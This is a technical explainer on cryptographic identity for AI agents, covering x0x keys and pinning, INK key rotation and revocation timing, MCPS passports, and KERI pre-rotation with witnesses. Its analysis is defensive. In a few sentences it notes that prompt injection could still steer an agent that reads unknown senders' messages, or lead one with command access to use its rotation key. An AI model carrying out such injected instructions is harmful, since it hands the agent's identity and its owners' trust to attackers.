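| Key | Who creates it | What it identifies | What it signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | The software | One installation of x0x | Connection set-up, and announcements of which agent the machine runs |
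| Agent | The software | The agent, on any machine | The agent's messages |
| User | A person, if they choose to | The agent's human backer | Certificates for agents |

Each ID is a hash of the corresponding public key, so all three IDs are self-certifying. If an operator copies the agent key to a new computer, the agent keeps the same agent ID but normally gets a new machine ID.

x0x calls the machine key "hardware-pinned", but it is an ordinary file, and anyone who copies it can use the same machine ID elsewhere. *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), a draft standard, instead ties an identity to a security chip whose key nobody can extract, where such a chip is available. One computer can also run several copies of x0x, each with its own machine ID, so a receiver can't count computers by counting machine IDs.

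### Which key vouches for which

A comment in the code of x0x 0.19.4 describes a chain in which the user certifies the agent and the agent certifies the machine, but the same file defines a certificate only for the link from user to agent. The user's key signs a purpose label, both public keys and the time of issue. Unlike AESP's certificates, this one has no expiry date and does not limit what the agent may do.

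The machine links itself to an agent by regularly broadcasting an announcement that names both and is signed with the machine key. A receiver hashes the machine's public key to check the machine ID, verifies the signature, and checks the user's certificate if there is one.

These checks show that the machine claims to run the agent, but any machine could make that claim about any agent. According to *IdentityAnnouncement*, part of the code documentation, the agent's key signs the envelope around the announcement. That is enough to confirm the claim if the receiver checks that the agent named in the announcement signed the envelope. But peers republish each other's announcements, and if they put them in new envelopes, the original agent's signature is lost. An attacker might then link someone else's agent to the attacker's machine without stealing a key. This risk is inferred from the documentation,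 which may omit a check that the software performs.

A false link between an agent and a machine would matter most for direct messages. In version 0.15.3, a sender could put any agent ID on a direct message, and x0x's *Security & Cryptography* warned that only the machine ID was authenticated. By version 0.19.47, a receiver treated the agent ID as verified only if an earlier announcement had linked that agent to the sending machine, so a false announcement could still lead the receiver to accept a false agent ID.

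The user's certificate has a similar weakness, because the agent's key doesn't sign it. Anyone who knows an agent's public key could issue a certificate claiming that agent as their own. A receiver should therefore rely on a certificate only if the agent itself presents it.

### When there is no user key

By default, an agent has no user ID. A receiver can then conclude that the holder of the agent's key signed a message, and can perhaps identify the sender's machine key, but it gets no information about the operator or principal. It also can't determine whether two agents have the same operator.

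x0x leaves this choice to people on purpose. The code calls creating a human identity "an intentional act", and the software never creates a user key by itself. To include the user ID in announcements, a program must also set an option called `human_consent` to true. The consent then lasts until x0x restarts. However, agents control x0x through a local interface, using a bearer token that they read from a file. An agent could presumably set `human_consent` itself, so the option doesn't prove that a person agreed.

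An x0x certificate shows that whoever holds the user key vouched for the agent's key. x0x says this establishes that "this agent belongs to this human", but people make user IDs on their own computers with no outside check. The receiver therefore still needs a reason to connect the key with a person, such as having compared IDs face to face. A user key is useful even without a name attached, because two agents that present certificates from the same key have the same backer. AgentMesh and Clawdentity require a responsible person.

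### A stolen agent key

Suppose agent A runs on a laptop, and a thief copies A's key, but not the laptop's machine key, to another computer. Peer B has pinned A to the laptop, meaning that B accepts A only with the laptop's machine ID. The code of x0x 0.18.2 shows what happens next:

1. The thief's computer announces that it runs agent A. Its own machine key signs the announcement, and A's stolen key signs the envelope. Both signatures verify.
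2. B finds A among its contacts and checks that it hasn't blocked A.
3. B sees that A is pinned and looks for the thief's machine ID on A's list of pinned machines.
4. The ID isn't there, so B rejects the pair, even if it has marked A as trusted.

B drops the announcement and doesn't record a link between A and the thief's machine, so a direct message from that machine would not count as verified.

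The pin may not protect topic messages in the same way. *IdentityType*, also from the code documentation, describes the pin as applying to messages in general. But x0x describes a topic message as carrying the sender's identity and signature, without mentioning a machine ID. The connection identifies only the last relay, so if the message has no machine ID, B has nothing to compare with the pin and the thief could still publish as A.

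### When pinning fails

An attacker who controls the laptop can use both keys without copying them, and B will see the expected pair. Malware could also copy them, because x0x stores both in the same folder by default. If the operator has a user key, it is there too, and a thief who takes it can certify new agents in that person's name. Pinning therefore helps mainly against a thief who has only the agent key, perhaps from a second machine that once ran the agent.

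Pinning also blocks an honest agent that moves to a new machine. If A's operator buys a new laptop and copies only the agent key, B rejects A as it would the thief. B can pin several machines, so before the move the operator can send B a direct message from the old laptop asking it to add the new one. If the old laptop is already lost, announcing the new laptop doesn't help, because a thief would send the same message. The operator then needs another way to reach B's operator. Copying the machine key as well avoids the problem, but then the old laptop can pass as the new one if the keys are still on it.

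If B never pinned A, B accepts the thief's announcement when it has marked A as trusted, and accepts it with a flag when A is only known. B could still pin A later by choosing from a list of machines on which it has observed A, but that list may include the thief's machine if the thief has already made an announcement.

According to the limits x0x lists for version 0.19.21, A can't replace a stolen key and keep its ID. Its operator has to create a new agent, and each peer has to block the old one separately. If the thief doesn't have the user key, a certificate signed with it would show peers that the same user backs the new agent. But peers store trust by agent ID, so someone would still have to trust the new agent on each peer. The stolen agent would also keep its old certificate, which never expires.

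### Trusting a sender is a separate decision

A message with an invalid signature never reaches the agent. B's treatment of validly signed messages depends on the level it has given the sender, as x0x 0.32.1 documents:

| Contact level | What B does with a validly signed message |
|---|---|
| Blocked | Drops it silently |
| Unknown | Delivers it with a label and leaves the decision to the agent |
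| Known | Delivers it normally |
| Trusted | Delivers it and allows it to trigger actions |

The signature is equally valid at every trust level. B bases the level on its own experience with, or information about, the sender and doesn't share it with other peers. x0x has no network-wide reputation, and even if B trusts C and C trusts A, B still treats A as unknown. Creating many fake agents that vouch for one another is therefore useless. But B also gets less help judging strangers than a DarkMatter agent, which can ask its peers for their impressions.

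x0x's introduction says that unknown agents "can't influence your agent" until its owner trusts them. That is too strong, because B receives their messages. If B's software passes the text to a language model, a prompt injection could work despite the label. As in DarkMatter, a blocked agent can also return with a new key. x0x is stricter about files, which it accepts only from trusted contacts by default. It also doesn't let other agents run commands on B's machine unless the operator turns this on and lists the permitted commands.

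In version 0.19.47, direct messages arrive without a trust level, so the documentation tells developers to look up the sender and machine before acting on one.

The pinning check can also give a misleading result. It runs before the check for "known" or "trusted" and returns "accept" if the machine matches, the same result as for a trusted contact. So if an operator pins an unknown agent as a precaution, that agent gets a more favourable result than it did before. Software that lets an agent trigger actions should also check the agent's contact level.

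### What a quantum computer would do to Ed25519

x0x signs with a scheme called ML-DSA-65 because a large quantum computer could work out an Ed25519 private key from the public key. The toy version with powers of 2 modulo 23 shows how. The public key is 13, and the secret a satisfies 2^a = 13. Take the expression

2^x × 13^y modulo 23

and increase x by 4 and y by 1. This multiplies the result by 2^4 × 13 = 208, which is 1 modulo 23, so the value stays the same. Since 13 is 2^a, the change also multiplied the result by 2^(4 + a). Powers of 2 repeat every eleven steps, so 4 + a must be a multiple of 11, and a is 7.

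For Ed25519, the matching expression is x·B + y·A, and finding a change to x and y that leaves its value the same reveals the private number in the same way. Ordinary computers can't find such a change quickly when the numbers have 77 digits. A quantum computer would be able to, using a method that Peter Shor published in 1994. The attacker would need only the public key, which agents give out freely.

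ML-DSA-65 has no repeating pattern of this kind to find. IETF's *ML-DSA in Certificates* (2025) describes the ML-DSA family as quantum-resistant and notes that NIST, the US standards institute, has standardised it. Roughly, the signer has two secret lists of small numbers, s and e, and publishes a large table M and the result

t = M·s + e.

Adding e prevents anyone from solving for s with ordinary algebra, and nobody knows an efficient alternative for ordinary or quantum computers. This judgment is based on known attacks, as is the judgment that Ed25519 is secure against ordinary computers, but researchers have had less time to look for weaknesses in ML-DSA.

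### The cost in size

An ML-DSA-65 public key contains 1,536 numbers of 10 bits each and a 32-byte seed from which software rebuilds the table M. The sizes that x0x uses are far larger than Ed25519's:

| | Ed25519 | ML-DSA-65 |
|---|---|---|
| Public key | 32 bytes | 1,952 bytes |
| Signature | 64 bytes | 3,309 bytes |
| Keys and signatures in an announcement with a user certificate | 224 bytes | 12,474 bytes |

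The last row includes three public keys and two signatures, but not the envelope. The signature makes up nearly all of a short signed message. With an ML-DSA-65 signature, OpenMolt's 25-byte disk warning would grow to 3,334 bytes, all of which every relay would have to carry. Like libp2p's RSA peer IDs, an x0x agent ID is only a hash, so a receiver must also get the public key separately.

### Forged messages and recorded secrets

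Encryption needs protection from quantum computers sooner than signatures do, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once a large enough quantum computer exists. Replacing the encryption then would not protect traffic already recorded. x0x therefore has good reason to use a quantum-resistant method, ML-KEM-768, to agree on encryption keys now.

A signature forged in 2040 can't deceive an agent in 2026. A network could therefore use Ed25519 until shortly before computers can forge its signatures, as long as its agents switch schemes in time and then refuse Ed25519 signatures. The exception is a signature needed as evidence later, such as one on a long-term contract. Once anyone can forge Ed25519 signatures, an old one no longer proves who wrote the message, unless there is reliable evidence that it existed before then.

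x0x has another reason to start early. An agent ID is a hash of a key that the agent can't replace, so changing the signature scheme later would probably give every agent a new ID and force its peers to decide again whether to trust it. The project itself cites a regulatory reason, the EU's 2030 target for quantum-resistant cryptography.

### Hybrid signatures

Senders can also sign each message with both Ed25519 and ML-DSA-65. A forger then has to break both schemes to deceive a receiver that checks both signatures, so messages are still protected if a quantum computer breaks Ed25519 or someone finds a flaw in ML-DSA. *OpenA2A Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Fane, 2026) proposes this for AI agents. It requires every agent to have an Ed25519 key and recommends that agents also support a hybrid pair.

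A hybrid signature is an Ed25519 signature and an ML-DSA-65 signature joined end to end, 3,373 bytes in all. Older software can check the Ed25519 part and ignore the rest, so a network can switch gradually. But receivers that do this get no protection from a quantum computer. For a network like x0x that already uses ML-DSA-65, adding Ed25519 would make each signature about 2% longer.

Fane also describes a portable credential, a signed statement of an agent's identity, permissions and trust level. If a credential declares an ML-DSA-65 signature, the receiver must check both that signature and the Ed25519 one. An attacker who could forge Ed25519 signatures might leave out the declaration to avoid the ML-DSA-65 check, much as an attacker strips signatures under libp2p's LaxSign. A receiver can prevent this by refusing any credential without both signatures, which is reasonable because Fane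 describes all these credentials as hybrid.

The draft still uses Ed25519 alone when an agent has to prove its identity live. The receiver sends the agent a random challenge, and the agent signs it with its Ed25519 key. Someone with a quantum computer could work out that key, present a copy of the agent's genuine hybrid credential and answer the challenge as the agent. To prevent this, the agent would have to sign the challenge with both keys.

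## INK: replacing a key that peers have stored

INK, a messaging protocol for agents, lets an agent keep its name when its key changes, whereas an x0x agent whose key is stolen needs a new ID. INK also specifies when peers should replace their stored copy of the key.

INK stands for Inter-agent Networking Kernel. Its publisher, tulpa, runs a professional networking service in which each user has an agent that arranges introductions and meetings. According to tulpa's *Protocol*, these agents use INK for all their messages to each other. In May 2026 tulpa was admitting a small group of professionals and had a waitlist for others, and its *INK Protocol* labels version 0.1 a draft. The rotation rules have therefore probably had little testing in practice.

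Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a public web document with its name, address and keys. A peer fetches the card, stores the keys and checks the agent's messages against them. Some INK names contain the agent's first public key, which a peer can use until it has seen the card. After that, tulpa's *Key Rotation* requires the peer to use only the keys on the card. If none of them verifies a message, the peer must not try the key in the name or one it saved at first contact, since a thief might have the matching private key.

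This rule gives up some of pinning's protection. A DarkMatter peer can treat a changed key as a warning, but an INK peer accepts whatever keys the card lists. The format in tulpa's *Agent Card* has no field for a signature on the card, so peers depend on whoever controls the card's web address, much as Pilot's peers depend on its registry. A thief who has only the signing key presumably can't change the card. In KERI, each agent commits to its next key in advance, which guards against thieves who try to rotate the key themselves.

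The tulpa document *Identity & Binding* relies on a record in the owner's account on the AT Protocol, the open system behind the social network Bluesky, for evidence about the person behind an agent. The record lists the agent's key. If the server hosting the account is honest, the record shows that whoever controls the account vouches for that key. The tulpa *Compliance Checklist*, from March 2026, tells receivers to check messages against the single key in this record and doesn't mention rotation. An owner should therefore update both the record and the card, because peers that follow only the checklist may otherwise reject the new key and continue to accept the old one.

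### A planned rotation

In the sample card that tulpa provides, an agent replaces a key called sig-2025-11 with one called sig-2026-03. If the agent is A, the rotation goes as follows:

1. A creates a new key pair and adds the public key to its card, beside the old one. The new key is valid from 25 March 2026.
2. A raises the card's key-set version, here to 7, so that peers can tell which copy is newer.
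3. A signs its messages with the new key and adds `keyId=sig-2026-03` to the message header.
4. A marks the old key as retired. Its validity ends on 1 April, a week after the new key's begins.

Suppose peer B has stored a copy of peer A's card that lists only the old key. A's first message signed with the new key has a key name that B doesn't recognise, so B must fetch the card again. B finds the new key there and verifies the message.

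The signed text in tulpa's *Authentication* doesn't include the key name, so a relay could change the name. That does little harm, because B tries the other keys on the card before rejecting a message. But anyone can send B junk messages with invented key names, and B must fetch a card for each one, so it would need to limit how often it fetches cards.

Both keys are valid for a week, so an operator who runs A on several machines can switch them one by one. Messages in transit need much less time, because B rejects any signed message more than five minutes old. Encryption keys need a longer overlap because B may encrypt a message using an old copy of A's card, and A can read that message only if it still has the old private key. For planned rotations, tulpa recommends that both encryption keys work for at least seven days.

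### Whether peers accept a retired key

A key on the card can have one of three statuses:

| Status | Does A sign with it? | Does B accept new messages under it? | Does B accept older records under it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Retired | No | The rules conflict | Yes, if their date falls within the key's validity |
| Revoked | No | No | B decides, if their date is before the revocation |

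According to tulpa's table of statuses, peers don't accept new messages signed with a retired key. But in its verification procedure, peers try retired keys after the active ones. A peer that follows the procedure could accept a new message from someone who found a retired key in an old backup.

B could avoid this by rejecting new messages dated after the old key's validity ended. Because A's owner can't be sure every peer does this, the owner should delete old private keys once they are no longer needed. If a key may have leaked, the owner should mark it as revoked, even if it is already retired, because peers never try revoked keys.

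### A stolen key, minute by minute

In an emergency there is no overlap. The owner immediately publishes a card with a higher version number that marks the stolen key as revoked and gives the time of revocation. A starts signing with a new key at once. Some encrypted messages in transit may become unreadable, which tulpa considers acceptable.

B may not see the new card for some time, because tulpa recommends that peers store a card for an hour.

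| Time | Event | B's response to the thief's messages afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | A thief copies A's signing key | Accepts them |
| 12:05 | B fetches A's card and stores it for an hour | Accepts them |
| 12:10 | A's owner revokes the key | Still accepts them |
| 13:05 | B's copy expires and B fetches the card again | Rejects them |

B must also fetch the card early in four situations, but the thief's messages cause none of them:

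- **A signature fails under every active key that B has stored.** The thief's signatures pass.
- **A message has an unknown key name.** The thief can use the old name or leave it out.
- **B learns of a higher version number.** The thief has no reason to mention one.
- **B can't encrypt to A because the key doesn't match.** This can happen only when B writes to A, and only if A has changed its encryption key as well.

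The thief can therefore deceive B for 65 minutes, 55 of them after the revocation. If B had fetched the card just before 12:10, the thief could have deceived it for almost an hour after the revocation. Across many peers with copies of evenly spread ages, the average would be half an hour after the revocation.

*Key Rotation* doesn't specify what B should do if it can't reach the card at 13:05. If B keeps using its old copy, a thief who can block that connection gains more time.

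### Cutting the delay

A can end the delay by sending B any message signed with the new key. B has no stored key with that name, so it will fetch the card and find the revocation. If A leaves the name out, the signature won't verify with any of B's stored keys, and B will fetch the card then too. tulpa lists a "ping" message with no content, which A could send to every contact right after revoking the key.

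INK also has an optional advisory message that gives the new version number and lists the replaced keys. tulpa defines it for planned rotations, as a hint to fetch the card. It is more useful there than in an emergency, because A can sign it with the old key and send it before switching. In an emergency, A would sign it with the new key, so it would have about the same effect as a ping. A thief gains nothing by forging an advisory, since B would fetch the real card and find the revocation.

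Neither message helps with peers that A doesn't know have stored its card, or with peers whose connection the thief can block. A shorter storage time protects those peers too:

| How long B stores the card | Message from A under the new key | When B stops accepting the thief |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | None | 13:05 |
| One hour | 12:12 | 12:12 |
| Ten minutes | None | 12:15 |
| Not at all | None | 12:10 |

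Fetching cards more often increases traffic. A peer in constant contact with 1,000 agents would fetch about 24,000 cards a day with a one-hour limit and 144,000 with a ten-minute limit. A peer that stored no cards couldn't verify any message from A while the server with A's card was down.

### Credentials that expire by themselves

Revocation works only after someone notices the theft. Websites have the same problem with certificates, which are signed statements that a key belongs to a particular name. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, announced that any website can now get a certificate valid for only 160 hours from Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit issuer. McPherrin calls revocation unreliable and notes that with a longer-lived certificate, a stolen key may remain useful for up to 90 days. The six-day certificates don't include an address where browsers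 could check for revocation, according to ISRG, which runs Let's Encrypt. As of July 2026, *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* reports that the vast majority of Let's Encrypt certificates still last 90 days, though industry rules will set a maximum of 47 days from March 2029.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. Engineers from OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business helped write the draft, which an IETF working group has since adopted. In INK, permissions that one agent passes to another already expire, by default after one to four hours.

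A short certificate lifetime doesn't help much against an unnoticed theft if the key stays the same. The issuer would certify the stolen key again, and the thief could present the new certificate, which is public. Kasselman and colleagues point to SPIFFE, an identity system for software, which supplies a new key with each credential. If A got a new key and credential every hour, a key stolen at 12:00 would stop working by 13:00 even if nobody noticed the theft. A thief who controlled A's machine could still take each new key as it arrived.

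With INK, a thief can keep using a stolen key for as long as the theft goes unnoticed. But if the owner notices within minutes, INK's one-hour delay gives the thief much less time than the 160-hour lifetime of a short-lived web certificate. Short-lived credentials also require an issuer that agents can always reach. An INK agent could rotate its own key every hour without an issuer, but this would stop a thief only at peers that refuse retired keys.

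### Recovery rules in MCPS

*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) combines expiry with revocation. The draft adds signatures to MCP, the tool protocol that DarkMatter uses. Each agent has a passport, a certificate usually signed by a trust authority. In a routine rotation, the agent gets a passport for its new key, and the authority revokes the old passport once the new one is in use.

After its key is stolen, an agent's request for a new passport includes a hash of the old public key, so the authority can find and revoke every passport for that key. Sharif's draft describes the hash as a way to verify the request, but anyone who has seen the old passport can compute the hash. The authority needs other evidence that the request comes from the owner, such as a new check that the requester controls the agent's web address. Otherwise, an attacker could get an honest agent's passport revoked.

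Sharif also recommends a grace period in which peers accept both the old and new passports and doesn't limit it to routine rotations, even though after a theft it would only give the thief more time.

Peers have to check for revocation only at L4, the draft's highest trust level. They can reuse a revocation list for 300 seconds, and if they can't get a new one after that, they must reject the passport. At levels L1 to L3, they don't check by default.

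Singla's *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (2026), a different protocol from the AIPs of Prakash and Fane, bases the revocation check on the action's risk. For lower-risk actions, receivers use a revocation list that the registry must update within 15 minutes. For sensitive actions, they query the registry every time.

| Scheme | Longest use of a stolen key after revocation |
|---|---|
| INK with a one-hour storage time | 1 hour |
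| MCPS at L4, with no grace period | 5 minutes |
| MCPS at L1 to L3, by default | Until the passport expires (six months after issue in Sharif's sample) |
| Singla's AIP, lower-risk actions | About 15 minutes |
| Singla's AIP, sensitive actions | None |
| Six-day web certificate | 6 days 16 hours |

### Messages signed before anyone noticed

Suppose that at 12:06 A signs a message to B agreeing to a meeting, and the thief signs another asking B for a client list. Both signatures verify under the same key, so B can't tell from the signatures which message is genuine. If B sends the list at 12:07, revoking the key at 12:10 doesn't undo the disclosure. INK has a message for retracting earlier messages, but the owner would first have to find out about the thief's request.

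B also has to decide what to do with older records signed with the revoked key. tulpa lets each peer choose whether to accept those dated before the revocation. If B accepts them, it also accepts what the thief signed between 12:00 and 12:10, but rejecting them loses evidence of every genuine agreement that A signed with that key. AgentKey, a service that stores agents' public keys, never verifies signatures with revoked keys. It also recommends revoking the old key after a routine rotation, which leaves the service unable to verify A's earlier signatures. INK avoids this by treating retired keys differently from revoked ones.

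The owner could backdate the revocation to 12:00, but that would exclude the genuine messages from those ten minutes along with the thief's. An owner who regretted an agreement could also backdate a revocation to disown it. Often the owner won't know when the theft happened.

The dates on the records may also be false, because the signer writes them. At 12:30 the thief could sign a record dated 11:00. If it arrived as a new message, B would reject it as too old, but someone who saw it months later as an old record would have only the written date to go by. Once a key may have been stolen, a signature can't establish which agent sent a message or when, although Sharif describes a signed message as evidence of both.

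An independent log can provide a more reliable date. tulpa's *Witness Service* describes one in which agents record signed events, such as sending a message. The service returns a signed receipt with its own timestamp, and outsiders can check that the service hasn't changed earlier entries. If the thief submitted the false record at 12:30, the receipt would show that it arrived after the revocation.

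The log might also help the owner discover a theft. Each agent's events have consecutive numbers, and the service refuses any event that isn't next in the sequence. If the thief logged event 43, the service would refuse A's own event 43, a sign that someone else was using the key. But a thief can deceive B without logging anything. If A normally logs every message, a missing entry is some evidence of forgery, although A could also have left out a genuine message to deny it later.

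In tulpa's sample, a logged event contains the message's ID but no hash of its text. The receipt therefore dates the ID but doesn't establish the message's text. Someone with the stolen key could sign a different text under the same ID, and the log entry would match both texts.

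## KERI: committing to the next key in advance

In Pilot Protocol and DarkMatter, an agent's old key authorises its replacement, so anyone who has copied the old key can switch peers to a key of their own and lock the owner out. INK avoids this only by relying on whoever controls a web address.

Samuel Smith described KERI, a general identity protocol, in *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)* (2019). In its method, called pre-rotation, the owner commits to the next key before using it, so the current key alone is not enough to authorize its replacement. Trust Over IP's *KERI specification*, which Smith also wrote, gives the current rules.

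### A commitment to an unseen key

KERI records key changes in a numbered series of signed entries, called events. Suppose agent A starts with the key pair K0. Its owner also creates a second pair, K1, and stores it unused.

| Event | Public key it publishes | What it commits to | Key that signs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | K0 | Hash of K1 | K0 |
| 1 | K1 | Hash of K2 | K1 |
| 2 | K2 | Hash of K3 | K2 |

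To rotate, the owner publishes event 1, which reveals K1's public key. Peers hash that key, compare the result with the hash in event 0, and check that K1 signed the event. Rotation doesn't require K0, so the owner can rotate even after losing it.

A thief who has copied only K0 can sign messages as A until peers learn of a rotation. But to rotate, the thief would need a key pair whose public key has the hash in event 0. The thief's own key has a different hash, so peers would reject the event. Guessing wouldn't help either. Trust Over IP imagines an attacker with a million supercomputers, each making 2^50 guesses a second. That is about 2^95 guesses a year, so trying 2^128 possibilities would take

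2^128 / 2^95 = 2^33 years,

or about 8.6 billion years.

Event 0 contains a hash of K1 instead of the public key itself to protect against a large quantum computer, which couldn't recover the public key from its hash. If such a computer appeared unexpectedly, the owner could use K1 once, to authorise a switch to a quantum-resistant key. Peers should already have received the switch by the time an attacker worked out K1's private key. One example in the specification puts the next public key itself in the field meant for its hash. Software that copied the example would lose the protection against quantum computers, and peers that expected a hash would reject the rotation.

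### When the thief has K1 as well

A thief who has K1 can rotate the keys, even without K0, by publishing an event 1 that commits to the thief's own next key. The owner can still sign a competing event 1, but peers keep whichever version reaches them first. If they keep the thief's version, the owner can't make the next rotation and has lost the identifier.

KERI has no administrator who could return a stolen identifier to its owner. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees a worldwide system of ID codes for companies, uses KERI for digital credentials called vLEIs. Under GLEIF's *verifiable LEI (vLEI) Ecosystem Governance Framework v4.0 Technical Requirements Part 1* (2026), the only option after such a theft is to abandon the identifier and rebuild reputation with a new one. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for a network of agents, lets the network's governing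 body intervene when an owner has lost the controlling key and has no recovery key.

Losing K1 is less urgent than having it stolen, because A can go on signing with K0, but A can never replace K0. An owner can reduce both risks by committing to several next keys and requiring only some of them to sign, such as two of three. GLEIF requires the organisations that issue vLEIs to use at least a two-of-three arrangement and to keep each key in a separate place.

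### How a peer replays the log

A's events form its key event log. Each event after the first contains a hash of the one before it, so nobody can change an old event without breaking the chain. A's identifier is normally a hash of event 0. (Event 0 also contains the identifier, so the software fills that space with placeholder characters while it computes the hash.)

Suppose peer B receives a message from A for the first time, along with the three events in the table. B does the following:

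1. B hashes event 0, checks that the result is A's identifier, and checks the signature with K0.
2. B checks that event 1 has the next number and contains the hash of event 0.
3. B hashes the key revealed in event 1, compares the result with the commitment in event 0, and checks the signature with K1.
4. B does the same for event 2 and finds that K2 is the current key.
5. B checks the message's signature with K2.

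A's identifier stays the same through every rotation because event 0 never changes. A DarkMatter agent's name, by contrast, can't outlive its key.

B can accept the log from anyone, because a relay can't alter an event without making a hash or signature check fail. But a relay can leave out the latest events, and B would then keep accepting an old key, as an INK peer does when it has an old copy of an agent's card.

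The owner can also add hashes of other documents to the log and sign them with the current key. If event 5 contains the hash of a contract and event 6 is a rotation, A agreed to the contract before the rotation, whatever date is written on the contract.

A thief with the current key can add such entries too, but the owner can displace them. If the thief adds events 5 and 6, the owner can publish a rotation as event 5. Peers then mark both of the thief's entries as disputed and continue from the owner's version. A rotation can't displace another rotation, except for the delegated identifiers described below. Under the specification, the owner is still responsible for any harm the stolen key caused.

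### Showing different histories to different peers

The person who controls the keys may also be dishonest. Suppose A's owner signs two versions of event 1 with K1. The version sent to B commits to K2, and the version sent to C commits to another key, K2′. The owner then sends each peer a matching event 2. B now believes that A's key is K2, and C believes that it is K2′.

A signs an order to B with K2 and later denies it. When B shows C the order, C finds no K2 in its copy of A's log and rejects the signature. Each log passes every check in the previous list, so neither peer can detect the deception alone.

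KERI's first defence is a group of servers called witnesses. The owner names them in event 0 and sets how many must confirm each event. A witness signs a receipt for the first valid version of an event that it receives and rejects other versions, apart from permitted recoveries. B accepts an event only if enough witnesses have signed receipts for it.

Let N be the number of witnesses, F the number that are dishonest, and M the number of receipts required. Each honest witness confirms one version, while a dishonest witness may confirm both. Two versions can therefore get at most

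(N − F) + 2F = N + F

receipts between them. They need 2M to both pass, so at most one can pass if 2M is greater than N + F. With five witnesses and one of them dishonest, M has to be at least four. Setting it at four also lets A rotate while one witness is offline.

GLEIF requires at least five witnesses for its own main identifier. The number on any one hosting provider, on any one continent or in any one jurisdiction must be smaller than the number of receipts required. This stops a provider from confirming an event by itself, but it doesn't stop the provider from helping a dishonest owner get two conflicting versions of an event confirmed. For example, if there are five witnesses and four receipts are required, one provider could host three of the witnesses. Those three could confirm both versions, and the two honest witnesses could each confirm a different one, so each version would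 have four receipts.

Witnesses can also require a separate login from the owner before confirming an event. A thief with only K0 then can't add entries to the log but can still sign ordinary messages, which aren't sent to witnesses.

A dishonest owner can choose dishonest witnesses, so B needs a defence that A's owner doesn't control. B can use watchers, which are servers B chooses to keep copies of other agents' logs. GLEIF recommends using at least three watchers and requiring two to agree. A watcher treats the first version of an event it receives as the true one, a rule that Trust Over IP summarises as "first seen, always seen, never unseen".

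If B's and C's watchers compare their copies, they find two versions of event 1 with valid signatures from K1. Anyone can check this evidence. Under the specification, peers stop trusting the identifier unless the owner can resolve the conflict through a permitted recovery. The evidence doesn't show whether the owner cheated or a thief had K1.

The first-seen rule also protects a log against keys stolen much later. Someone who steals K1 years after event 1 can write a rival version, but peers that have the original will reject it. The thief could deceive only a newcomer with no access to the original, so owners benefit from spreading their logs widely. GLEIF links to its main identifier's log from ten of its own servers across six continents and from GitHub, LinkedIn and X.

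### Where an agent's next key belongs

An agent that signs messages all day needs its current key where its software can use it. It doesn't need the next key until a rotation, so the owner can keep that key on a disconnected hardware device or on a computer that the agent can't log in to. If K0 and K1 are in the same folder, malware that takes one will probably take both. A prompt injection might also cause an agent that can run commands on its machine to use K1.

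Like Ghosh's design, *AgentKernel* (2026) and *InterSAGE* (2026) keep the agent's key in a separate program that signs on request. *InterSAGE* describes three levels of protection: a file with restricted access, the operating system's key store, and secure hardware that the key never leaves. A separate signing program protects the current key well. It isn't enough for the next key if the agent can request signatures made with that key, because a single one can transfer control of the identifier.

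The owner also has to create the next key independently of the current one. Suzuki notes that software that derives a new key from a stolen secret gives no protection, since the thief can derive the same key. The KERI specification allows owners to derive a series of keys from one secret to save storage. If that secret is on the agent's machine, a thief who finds it can derive K0, K1 and every later key.

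The simple sequence in the first table has another weakness for agents. After the first rotation, K1 moves to the agent's machine, where the agent uses it to sign messages all day. A thief who copies K1 from that machine can't make the next rotation, but can write a rival event 1 and show it to newcomers.

KERI can prevent this by giving signing and rotation to different keys, an arrangement the specification calls custodial rotation. Here the agent's machine holds the keys S0, S1 and S2, while the owner holds R1, R2 and R3:

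| Event | Agent's signing key | Owner's key revealed for this rotation | What it commits to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | S0 | None | Hash of R1 |
| 1 | S1 | R1 | Hash of R2 |
| 2 | S2 | R2 | Hash of R3 |

R1 and S1 both sign event 1. R1 authorises the change but cannot validly sign A's messages, and the agent's machine never holds it. If a hosting company runs the agent, the owner can move the agent to another company without the first company's help.

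The owner has to fetch a key from storage for every rotation, which is inconvenient. GLEIF recommends rotating its own signing keys at unpredictable times, between six months and two years apart, and requires a rotation whenever theft is likely. An agent's key is probably more exposed than GLEIF's and may need replacing more often. But rotating it every day would mean taking the stored key out every day, which would make that key easier to steal.

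### Letting the owner approve each rotation

Delegated identifiers reduce this problem. The owner and the agent each have their own identifier and log. The agent's event 0 includes the owner's identifier, and the owner's log contains a hash of that event. Every later rotation by the agent also needs an approving entry in the owner's log.

The owner can sign these approvals with an ordinary signing key, so the owner's next key can stay offline. Keeping the agent's next key on the agent's machine is also less risky, because a thief who takes both of the agent's keys can write a rotation, but peers won't accept it without the owner's approval. A thief who has only the owner's keys can't rotate the agent's key either.

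If the thief tricks the owner into approving one rotation, the owner and agent can still displace it with a newer one, provided they have a copy of the agent's next key. Once the owner approves a second rotation by the thief, recovery is impossible. The protection depends on someone checking each request. The specification warns owners not to automatically approve a rotation that replaces too many of the agent's witnesses, since a thief might want to install new ones.

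According to GLEIF's rules, the owner can recover whether the agent's next key is lost or stolen. The specification seems to allow recovery from a loss only if a copy of the key survives, because that key has to sign the rotation. Owners should therefore keep a backup away from the agent. Without one, an owner could still create a new delegated identifier, but peers would have to learn that it belongs to the same agent.

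### Complexity and reliance on witnesses

KERI is much more complicated than pinning a key. Its specification runs to 185 pages and defines its own data encoding. More rules leave more room for mistakes, such as the unhashed key in the worked example. Many of the parts are optional, though. For example, two agents that deal directly with each other can exchange logs without witnesses or watchers.

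*NostrAgent* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) describes a simpler version for AI agents. The prototype publishes identity records through Nostr, an open network of message relays, and each record contains a hash of the agent's next key. In tests, the owner could rotate the key, but an attacker with only the current key couldn't. A rotation took a median of 236 milliseconds on a local test network.

The prototype has no witnesses, so peers can't detect conflicting records sent to separate groups of relays, as Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge. Rotation is also less smooth than in KERI because peers accept the old key for up to an hour, and an agent has to reissue any permissions it granted with that key.

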